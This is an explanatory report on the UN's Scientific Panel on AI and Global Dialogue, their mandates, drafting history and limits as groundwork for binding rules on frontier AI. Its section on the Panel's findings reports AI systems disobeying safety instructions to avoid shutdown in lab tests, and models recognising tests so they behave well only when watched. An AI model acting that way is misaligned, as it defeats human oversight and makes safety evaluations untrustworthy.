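# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as groundwork for binding limits

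## What are the two UN bodies, and where do they come from?

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. It did so through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or "the 2025 resolution". The Panel's 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern the technology. The first Panel members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington, and the first Dialogue met in Geneva that July.

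Neither body can make rules, and the Assembly confined both to "the non-military domain". People who want international limits on the most powerful AI systems are still interested in them, because states rarely accept such limits without a shared assessment of the danger and a place to negotiate over it. The Panel could provide the assessment, and the Dialogue is a venue where all 193 UN member states may take part on formally equal terms.

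The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed both the Panel and the Dialogue. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but decided against one for the time being. It argued that continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue would meanwhile "ensure that the world is not surprised". It also said that a shared scientific understanding of a problem "is necessary to trigger a commonly accepted policy response", and pointed to the UN's climate panel as a model. A sceptic can reply that talks may just as easily become a substitute for rules. Neither mandate obliges governments to go beyond discussion.

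### What a binding limit would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. A system that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next, when stronger ones appear. A rule for frontier AI therefore needs a measurable proxy, and a common candidate is the amount of computing power a developer uses for training, the process by which a model learns from data.

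A binding limit is a rule of international law that obliges states to forbid or restrict some development or use of frontier AI. For example, a treaty could require each party to prohibit anyone on its territory from training a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (an illustrative number) unless international inspectors had first examined the data centre and the safety plan. The duty would fall on states, which would then have to pass laws for companies. The inspections would serve as verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Without them, a government that complied could not tell whether its rivals did. By contrast, a government can endorse a statement such as "developers should test powerful models before release" without taking on any legal obligation.

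In a footnote, the Advisory Body suggested that a UN policy dialogue could debate, for example, "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems", or a requirement that every AI system be transparent enough for people to trace its consequences to someone legally responsible.

The force of such a rule depends on the type of document it appears in. The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, makes decisions by resolution. A resolution on the UN's internal affairs takes effect at once, so the Assembly can found a panel, appoint its members and approve a budget. A resolution on the conduct of states is generally only a recommendation, and a government does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Governments can also endorse a political declaration, often at a summit. This puts their reputation at stake but creates no legal duty, and no parliament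 has to ratify it. A treaty does create legal duties, but only for states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Diplomats can negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, which can adopt the text by resolution, but the treaty still binds only the states that join it. States can also acquire legal duties through custom, when they follow a practice widely and consistently and treat it as law, but that usually takes years.

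Neither the 2025 resolution nor the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 (the Compact), which promised the two bodies, is a treaty. The Assembly adopted the Compact as an annex to a separate resolution. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) contrasts the resolution and the Compact with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty. It notes that the Compact "does not carry enforceable commitments" on human rights, environmental protection or sustainable development.

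*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts proposals for new organisations into seven models. The Panel fits the model of scientific consensus-building, and the Dialogue fits that of political consensus-building and norm-setting. A regulator that inspected training runs would fall under a separate model, the enforcement of standards or restrictions. All of these models were open to the Advisory Body when it began its work.

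### The Advisory Body and its interim report

Secretary-General António Guterres included an advisory body on AI in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation. He convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google chaired it.

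From the start, the group's terms of reference allowed its second report to include detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". They also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and national prerogatives, which left less room for a new regulator than the mention of an agency suggests.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its thirty-page interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December 2023, "a mere two months" after the group's formation, as the law professor David Kaye observed in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The members considered what work international governance would have to do, but did not yet choose an institution. In a press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) presented seven functions as the centre of the proposal.

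The members ranked these functions by institutional "hardness", roughly how much authority each would require. The softest was scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus. The next four were keeping national approaches compatible with each other and with agreed norms; mediating between standards and safety frameworks; helping with cross-border testing and liability rules; and pooling data, computing power and talent for development goals. Reporting and peer review came sixth, and "norm elaboration, compliance and accountability" was the hardest. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a summary by the UN-linked trade partnership eTrade for all, describes the hardest functions more explicitly, listing monitoring risks, coordinating emergency response and "developing binding accountability norms". In December 2023, a UN expert group thus included binding rules among the things the world might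 need.

### Why the final report proposed no agency

Over the next nine months of consultation, the Advisory Body held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and surveyed around 350 specialists on risk. The final report represents a majority consensus, and the members stated that they were not each expected to endorse every point.

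Much of the report argues for the UN as a venue. The members examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the G7's statement on advanced AI and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54. The seven are simply the G7's members, since no other country could have joined the G7's statement. The 118 are stronger evidence for the report's argument, because the sample also included initiatives with wider membership.

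The Advisory Body argued from this that wide participation matters for effectiveness as well as fairness. If some states stay outside, it said, developers and governments face pressure to compete by lowering their safety standards. It also said that prohibitions, which it called "red lines", "will only be enforceable if there is global buy-in to the norm" and compliance is monitored. This is the report's strongest claim for taking limits to a universal venue, but it is an assertion. The Advisory Body compared such prohibitions to the ban on human cloning but did not analyze how many states would have to join a limit on frontier AI for it to work. That number might be small when only a few countries can train the largest models.

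The members wrote in the report that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency," and they gave several reasons.

One objection in the feedback on the interim report was that states would have to take on treaty obligations before it made sense to set up machinery for monitoring, verification and enforcement, because inspectors need a rule to inspect against. That is a fair reason not to found an agency early, but it gives little reason not to negotiate the rule. States also haven't always followed this order. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged most countries to accept its inspections.

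Another reason was political. The members reported that during the consultations governments had so far shown little "appetite" for funding a large new organisation, and that nobody had yet made the case for one with enforcement powers. Some of the organisations that responded did want a body with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. The members chose to focus on "what could realistically be achieved within a year".

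They also doubted that the nuclear analogy would hold. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. They wrote that weaponised AI "promises to be neither". This argument is persuasive for AI in general but fits frontier AI less well. The members partly acknowledged this in a footnote, which notes that while the price of any given AI system falls, the cost of the most advanced ones rises, and these are "arguably the most important to control". A training run that needs a very large data centre is more like a uranium enrichment plant than like software on a laptop.

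The refusal was a postponement, and the Advisory Body said what might end it. The general condition was that the risks of AI should become "more serious, and more concentrated". Governments might then need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. The members named three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
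- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a human, corporate or state actor;
- indications that AI systems have qualities that suggest "superintelligence", which the members judged absent from the systems of 2024.

These tests are loose. The first requires only the "prospect" of an uncontrollable system, and the members wrote elsewhere in the same report that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution. Imperfect control is not the same as no control, but a government that wanted to call the first threshold met could already have cited the report. Others could hold off for a long time, because the Advisory Body gave no one the task of announcing that a threshold had been met. It noted that any decision to begin would "naturally, lie with Member States".

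The members warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI systems, governments that wait for a threat to appear may find that their response "will come too late". They proposed what they called a watching brief. The scientific panel would commission research on the need for an agency as part of a quarterly series of digests, and governments would use the policy dialogue to tell each other about serious AI incidents, much as they share information about nuclear safety or disease outbreaks. An early priority for the dialogue would be "the articulation of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". A small UN office would support both the panel and the dialogue. If an agency were eventually created, it might set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful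 uses.

In this design, the panel and the dialogue were meant to warn when it was time to make a decision that the Advisory Body had put off. Governments would determine how much of the design survived, and by then they had nearly finished negotiating their own text.

### What governments took into the Compact

The Advisory Body's final report appeared on 19 September 2024, according to *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had supported the members' work. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. Minkara calls the Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, which slightly oversimplifies the history, since governments had been negotiating the Compact well before the final report came out. But the Advisory Body's ideas had already reached them by then. It met member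 states to present its work on 12 January, 25 March and 22 April 2024, and the Compact refers by name to its proposal for a global fund.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers topics ranging from broadband to child safety online, and AI is the last of its five objectives. Governments pledged to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it, to make national approaches compatible, to help developing countries build and govern AI, and to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". They also committed to founding the Panel and starting the Dialogue. No clause forbids or restricts the development of any AI system, and governments are to carry out the whole Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". They agreed to hold a high-level review of the Compact (the Compact review) during the General Assembly session that opens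 in September 2027.

The Advisory Body had made seven recommendations. The table sets each one against what governments agreed in the Compact and the 2025 resolution.

| Recommendation, September 2024 | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of 30 to 50 members, with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | 40 members, one annual report, thematic briefs if the members see a need | Became the Panel |
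| Policy dialogue twice a year, including voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | One meeting a year of up to two days, with no mention of incidents | Became the Dialogue |
| AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards | A call on standards bodies to collaborate | Dropped |
| Capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres | Encouragement for partnerships and use of existing mechanisms | Weakened |
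| Global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options | Weakened |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Dropped |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate UN digital work as a whole | Weakened |

"Dropped" means that the two texts contain no such institution, even where governments kept some of the aim. The proposals that survived most fully were those for a panel to write reports and a forum for discussion. Where proposals called for money or staff, governments only requested or encouraged action. The Advisory Body had estimated the financing gap for AI capacity in poorer countries at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, less than one per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but governments would not commit to a fund.

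In September 2025 Mishra and Manger found that the resulting Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had secured "only a handful of posts" and relied heavily on voluntary contributions, although it was central to supporting both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources and mandates".

For binding limits, the smaller losses in the first two rows of the table may matter more than the loss of the fund. The monitoring role depended on the quarterly digests and the exchange of information about incidents, and governments left both out of the 2025 resolution. The Panel can still devote a thematic brief to the case for an agency, and a minister can still raise an incident at the Dialogue, but the Assembly did not ask for either.

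### From the Compact to the 2025 resolution

The Compact left the design of both bodies to later talks. In November 2024, General Assembly President Philémon Yang appointed the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead those talks (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025).

The talks took seven months. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* begins with an informal consultation on 17 January 2025. Companies, universities and civil society groups could submit written views during the first three weeks of February, and had their own meeting on 18 February. On 28 February the two ambassadors circulated a summary of the views they had heard, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It described a Panel that would do horizon scanning and "offer early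 warnings" on fast-moving technologies. For the Dialogue it listed only "non-binding outputs", so the idea that the yearly meeting might itself produce obligations was already absent before the first draft was written.

That draft followed on 19 March. Delegates went through it five times between 1 April and 12 May, and the ambassadors then issued four revisions, the last on 17 July. Delegates disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a civil society project's account that drew on regular reports of the talks, a late draft envisaged a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, the next draft reduced this to a declaration, and the final text refers only to consultations on "common understandings". Even the resolution would have been a non-binding recommendation to states.

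The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. In UN practice, this means that no delegation requested a vote. It doesn't show that all 193 members supported the text, since a government with reservations can let a resolution pass if it sees little in it worth opposing. The United States was willing to object that morning. It demanded a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It did not request a vote on the AI resolution, though its position later changed.

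The statements after the adoption suggest what supporters thought they had obtained. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building, sovereignty and a full role for the global South in shaping the rules. The delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, praised the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to participants other than governments. In the UN's account of the meeting, neither mentioned restricting AI development.

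The President of the General Assembly formally opened the Dialogue on 25 September 2025 at a meeting in New York. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reports that Guterres described it there as a space where governments, industry and civil society "can advance common solutions together".

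## What may the Panel and the Dialogue do, and what may they not?

The 2025 resolution sets out the powers of both bodies in 12 numbered paragraphs. Most of it deals with appointments, topics and meeting places. Three short passages matter more for binding limits. One restricts all work to non-military AI, paragraph 8 deals with common understandings, and paragraph 12 leaves the future of both bodies to the Compact review.

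### The Panel's mandate

The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so a member from Brazil does not represent Brazil's government. The Secretary-General proposes the 40 members after an open call, and the UN General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

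Some of these safeguards grew stronger during the negotiations. The two ambassadors who led the talks numbered their revised drafts rev1 to rev4. In rev2, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, they only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. In rev3, they made disclosure compulsory and introduced the cap on nationality. In rev4, they replaced the nationality cap with a cap on affiliation. The adopted text has both caps.

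The Panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe what a policy would probably achieve but may not tell governments to adopt it. For example, if they found that every model able to help a novice make a biological weapon had needed more than a certain amount of computing power to train, they could report this but could not recommend that states prohibit training above that amount.

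Some governments want more than this. The Assembly questioned the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", but India's delegate wanted the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

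The rule still allows work that negotiators could use. Ressa said members had discussed a thematic brief on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. Such a brief could compare ways to detect secret training runs without recommending that states ban them.

The Panel's limited access to evidence is a more serious constraint. The Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and gave it no right to test a model, enter a data centre or demand documents from a developer. Members therefore depend on what companies, governments and academics choose to share. Bengio told delegates that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies deploy AI without waiting for the results. A developer could know about a dangerous capability long before the Panel did.

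A scientific panel can be more closely linked to enforcement than the UN Panel is. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). These experts can issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and an alert can lead the Commission to investigate a model. The UN Panel can also publish a warning, but no official has the power to open an investigation in response.

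Delegates also trimmed the description of the Panel's work. The first draft, from March 2025, called for assessments of AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, through "timely and adaptive outputs". The business federation ICC (2025) reproduced the passage in its comments, and *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper from Oxford, drew on it to propose a working group on capabilities and risks. Both phrases were gone by rev2. Dropping "capabilities" has made little difference so far, since one of the Panel's seven working groups covers advances in AI itself. Dropping "timely" could matter more, because the Panel must produce only one output a year, and members decide whether to write anything in between.

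Neither UN officials nor governments review or approve the Panel's findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. This protects the Panel's independence, but it also means no government has accepted what the Panel writes. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the summaries harder for governments to disown in a negotiation.

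### The Dialogue's mandate

The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, and each meeting takes place alongside an existing UN conference. The Assembly described it as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share practices, so that AI can contribute to the UN's development goals and help to close digital divides. It listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
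- gaps in capacity, including access to high-performance computing;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility between different approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

A government could bring up limits on frontier AI under the themes of safety or human oversight. It could also do so outside the seven themes, since the Assembly introduced the list with "including". But the development purpose applies to the whole list, so a delegation that would rather discuss computing access for poorer countries could cite the text in support.

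The ambassadors added the theme of open models in rev3, and it may also work against limits. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. A rule against releasing dangerous models would restrict open models, which many developing countries see as their way into the technology.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the Co-Chairs' summary. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue "a non-negotiating format". Because governments do not negotiate the summary, the Co-Chairs can record a proposal that a consensus document would leave out, but a government can also ignore anything in it.

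### What changed between the drafts

Rev1, of 15 May 2025, proposed a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Plenary would discuss the Panel's work and elect half of the 20-person committee that would appoint the Panel's members. In rev2, the ambassadors removed both the Plenary and the committee and added the word "non-prescriptive" to the Panel's mandate, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Plenary would not have had the power to negotiate limits, but governments could have given that task more easily to a standing body of states than to a two-day conference.

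The table follows the three passages that matter most for limits through the later drafts.

| Version | Non-military scope | Agreement on AI governance | Future of the two bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev2, 4 June 2025 | Mentioned only in a description of the Compact | A chapter on AI in the Compact review | "Shall be reviewed" |
| Rev3, 24 June | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use | A General Assembly resolution before the Compact review | Continuation "may be considered and decided" |
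| Rev4, 17 July | The resolution and all activities of both bodies are "limited to" the non-military domain | A declaration that governments would negotiate | As in rev3 |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in rev4 | Common understandings, reached in consultations | As in rev3, with small changes of wording |

The non-military wording became more restrictive with each draft through rev4. In rev2 it appeared only in a description of the Compact as dealing with "the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that even this wording could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. A week later, rev3 applied the restriction to the resolution itself, and rev4 extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The published drafts do not show which delegations asked for these changes.

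The clause on agreement among governments was strongest in rev3, which planned for an Assembly resolution, so it did not weaken steadily from draft to draft. Developing countries probably helped strengthen it. Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China had refused to support rev2, and at the adoption the Group of 77 and China (2025) said it had sought "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that only states negotiate, since these would leave other participants with little influence. That is a reasonable concern about openness, but only states can make a treaty, so any route to binding limits must eventually include state-only negotiations.

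On 17 July the ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent governments rev4 as the "final draft". They placed it under a silence procedure, which meant that the text would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The bargaining evidently continued, because the Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, and by then "consultations" had replaced "negotiations".

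Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the Compact review and "further discussions". This paragraph is the only place in the resolution where the Assembly asked governments to agree on anything about how to govern AI. The Assembly did not specify what form the understandings should take or what they must at least contain. Governments could agree that losing control of frontier AI is a priority and that they should define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or they could produce a list of headings such as "safety" and "capacity-building". Neither result would be legally binding, but the first would give later negotiators something to work from.

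Camelli and de Mooij propose that the first two Dialogues lead to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", an agreement with annexes for governments to negotiate. One annex would contain a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the Dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate. Paragraph 8 offers a partial way around the problem, because the consultations are separate from the annual meeting, but the Assembly would probably have to give a clearer mandate for a text of that size.

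Paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to decide during the Compact review whether the two bodies' terms of reference should continue. The Assembly set no expiry date for either body, and according to IISD, the current Panel members serve until 11 February 2029, well after the review session opens in September 2027. But because paragraph 12 says only that the Assembly "may" decide, it is unclear what happens if governments cannot agree. Supporters of limits could use the review to ask for a stronger mandate, such as one to collect reports of serious incidents, while opponents could use it to weaken the two bodies or close them.

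### Money and staff

Paragraph 10 instructs that both bodies be supported "within existing resources". In UN budgeting, this means that the Assembly provides no extra money or posts, and offices that already have other duties must do the work. Camelli and de Mooij confirm that the UN allocated no new regular-budget resources to the Dialogue. Existing resources are also shrinking. The Assembly adopted a UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, which the United Nations said largely reflected a proposed 15 per cent reduction.

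The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its education, science and culture agency (UNESCO). The ambassadors named all three in the first draft, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* records, but dropped the names in the second revision (rev2). For the Dialogue, Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* lists the same three bodies plus the Secretary-General's executive office. The Panel's secretariat handles logistics and any other support the members request, but does not direct their scientific work.

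The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, which reprints Mishra and Manger's article, gives one reason the digital office had so few posts of its own in 2025. In December 2024 the committee that advises the Assembly on budgets recommended that the UN finance its work on the Compact in phases and asked for more clarity about some of the office's functions.

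The experts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly that most of them had attended two or three meetings a week while preparing their first report. He said a retreat in Madrid in April 2026 had been vital to finishing it, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings. The Panel therefore falls far short of the technical staff that monitoring frontier AI would require.

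Voluntary contributions are supposed to fill the gap. Paragraph 11 encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to give money, and provides that their contributions be made public. The ambassadors added the publicity condition in rev3. The paragraph does not stop an AI developer from helping to fund the experts who assess its products. Disclosure would let others see the conflict of interest but would not remove it, which is why Mishra and Manger called for clear criteria for vetting donors. Voluntary funding also gives rich states leverage, since a government that disliked the Panel's warnings could stop paying without having to vote against the Panel.

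### Could the two bodies run a binding limit?

The illustrative treaty from the previous section, with its inspections for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, would work only if someone performed at least six functions.

| Function | What the Panel can do | What the Dialogue can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish facts | Review existing research on capabilities and risks | Hear the Panel's report and let participants share experience | Access to unreleased models and a duty to report incidents |
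| Set a threshold | Compare the evidence for different thresholds | Discuss them, and put them forward as a topic for the common understandings | A body with authority to choose one |
| Adopt the obligation | Nothing | Build support among governments | A mandate to negotiate a treaty, and states willing to join it |
| Verify compliance | Assess how well methods of verification work | Let governments compare methods | Inspectors, and a right to enter data centres |
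| Respond to breaches | Explain the danger in general terms | Give governments a place to complain | A procedure for finding a breach, and agreed consequences |
| Amend the limit | Report each year on whether the evidence has changed | Discuss whether the limit needs to change | A procedure for changing the treaty quickly |

The Panel could contribute most to establishing facts and amending the limit. A threshold in computing power goes out of date as more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability with a smaller training run. Negotiators could address this by specifying in the treaty that the Panel's annual report is the basis for regular adjustments. The parties would still set the new threshold, so the Assembly would not have to turn the Panel into a regulator.

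Verification is the hardest gap to fill. The Panel could explain how inspectors might use records of chip sales or electricity consumption to find a large data centre, but it has no power to ask for those records. Better research would not solve this problem, because a government that suspects a rival of cheating needs information about that rival's computers. States would have to grant access by treaty and pay for an organisation to use it. Responding to breaches would be similarly difficult, because under the UN Charter only the Security Council can order states to impose sanctions, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

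Governments often give assessment, negotiation and inspection to separate organisations, and a scientific panel that also judged violations might lose the trust of the states it judged. Not every empty cell is therefore a failure of the 2025 resolution. The lack of a link from one function to the next matters more. If the Panel reported next year that developers could no longer control their most capable models, governments would hear the report at the Dialogue, but nobody would have to convene negotiations.

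### Can a non-military mandate cover frontier AI?

A frontier model can have both civilian and military uses. The same system can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it or an army's hackers can exploit it.

The adopted wording excludes AI "for military purposes", so the test is purpose rather than capability. On a natural reading, a general-purpose model that a company trains for the public stays within the mandate even if a defence ministry later buys access to it. The Panel has read its mandate in roughly this way. At the June briefing, Russia's delegate insisted that the Panel's work should concern only non-military AI. Bengio answered that the Panel had left out questions that were really about military applications, but had covered the use of AI in cyberattacks because criminals and terrorists could launch them too.

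The EU's AI Act offers some support for this approach. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but still places safety duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A civilian mandate can therefore cover much of frontier AI, as long as private companies train the leading models and sell them widely.

A binding limit on training would be harder to confine to civilian AI. Suppose two rival states ban companies from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model but exempt their armed forces. Either state could order a company to carry out the banned training run in a data centre labelled military and closed to inspectors. The other would have to assume this was happening and would have little reason to keep the ban itself. Nuclear inspection has a smaller version of this problem. Countries that have renounced nuclear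 weapons may still withdraw uranium from ordinary inspection to fuel submarine reactors, and arms control experts have long worried that a state could use this exemption to hide a weapons programme. A military exemption for AI would leave a larger gap, because a military training run could produce the very system the treaty was meant to prevent.

The present mandate thus allows scientific assessment of frontier AI and much of the early discussion about limits. Governments would also need authority to discuss military data centres before negotiating a training limit that rivals could trust. They could obtain it through a new Assembly resolution or by drawing on the UN's separate work on military AI. The peace research institute SIPRI reports that this work has included the Secretary-General's first report on the subject and an agreement to hold informal exchanges in 2026. A training run that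 served both a company's customers and an army would currently fall partly under each set of talks.

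## What has the Panel reported, and how far is it trusted?

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first thematic brief on 21 September. In both, it concluded that science cannot yet guarantee human control over AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Whether that conclusion can support a binding limit depends on the evidence behind it and on how far governments trust the Panel's members.

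### Who the members are

The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The General Assembly appointed them by vote in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most the 2025 resolution allows. Russia, Iran, Israel, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis are among the countries with one.

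At the launch of the July report, Maria Ressa told reporters that the group included physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a journalist, according to an automatic UN transcript. Ressa, the journalist, runs the Philippine news site Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and has worked for years on disinformation. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of the AI summits.

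### How they wrote the first report

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings before Guterres and the co-chairs presented the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran only to May. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting but answered to the Panel on content. The members left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

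Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". She said that because the 40 scientists came from different backgrounds, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pulled the text toward the centre. The report's disclaimer is weaker, describing a "broad consensus" and adding that no member is expected to endorse every point. Some members may therefore reject particular findings, and readers cannot tell which ones or how many members disagree.

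The members did report disagreement on economics. They cited forecasts that AI will raise productivity by less than one per cent over ten years, alongside a scenario in which full automation increases output tenfold while wages fall sharply. They also cited a roughly 15 per cent relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, along with Danish data that show almost no effect. But they did not present the arguments of experts who doubt the risk of losing control of AI agents.

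### The findings that matter for limits

The members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. For this they cited a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues. They also cited a 2025 finding by Needham and colleagues that language models can often recognise when they are being tested. This makes the tests less reliable, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested.

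The lack of a guarantee does not mean that disaster is likely, and the members did not estimate its probability. They also cited only one paper for the broader claim that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. That paper, by Soares and colleagues, dates from 2015, before modern language models. The claim may well be right, but a government that wanted to contest it could point to the citation.

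The finding on speed is based on firmer measurements. The evaluation organisation METR gives AI agents software tasks, records how long each takes a human expert, and works out the length of task at which an agent succeeds about half the time. According to the preliminary report, that length has doubled every four to seven months. Suppose governments took three years to negotiate a treaty, and the best agents could manage a two-hour task when talks began. By the end, agents would manage a task of about 70 hours at the slower rate, or about 1,000 hours, half a working year, at the faster one. The trend may not last that long, and software is easier to test than most work. Still, a limit based on the systems available when talks began could be obsolete by the time the treaty was signed.

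The members also reported that, according to research by Pilz and colleagues, the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China held 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91 per cent of notable models. The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML dominates the manufacture of machines that print advanced chips, TSMC the production of leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA the design of AI chips.

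These figures bear on the Advisory Body's assertion that prohibitions need global buy-in. The United States and China have jurisdiction over about nine tenths of the known capacity, so a limit on the largest training runs could have a large effect with very few parties. But the figures leave out secret clusters, and they count machines by location, although a company in one country can rent computers in another. If the two countries restricted training at home, developers would have a reason to move to states outside the agreement, and those states would then have to join for the limit to hold.

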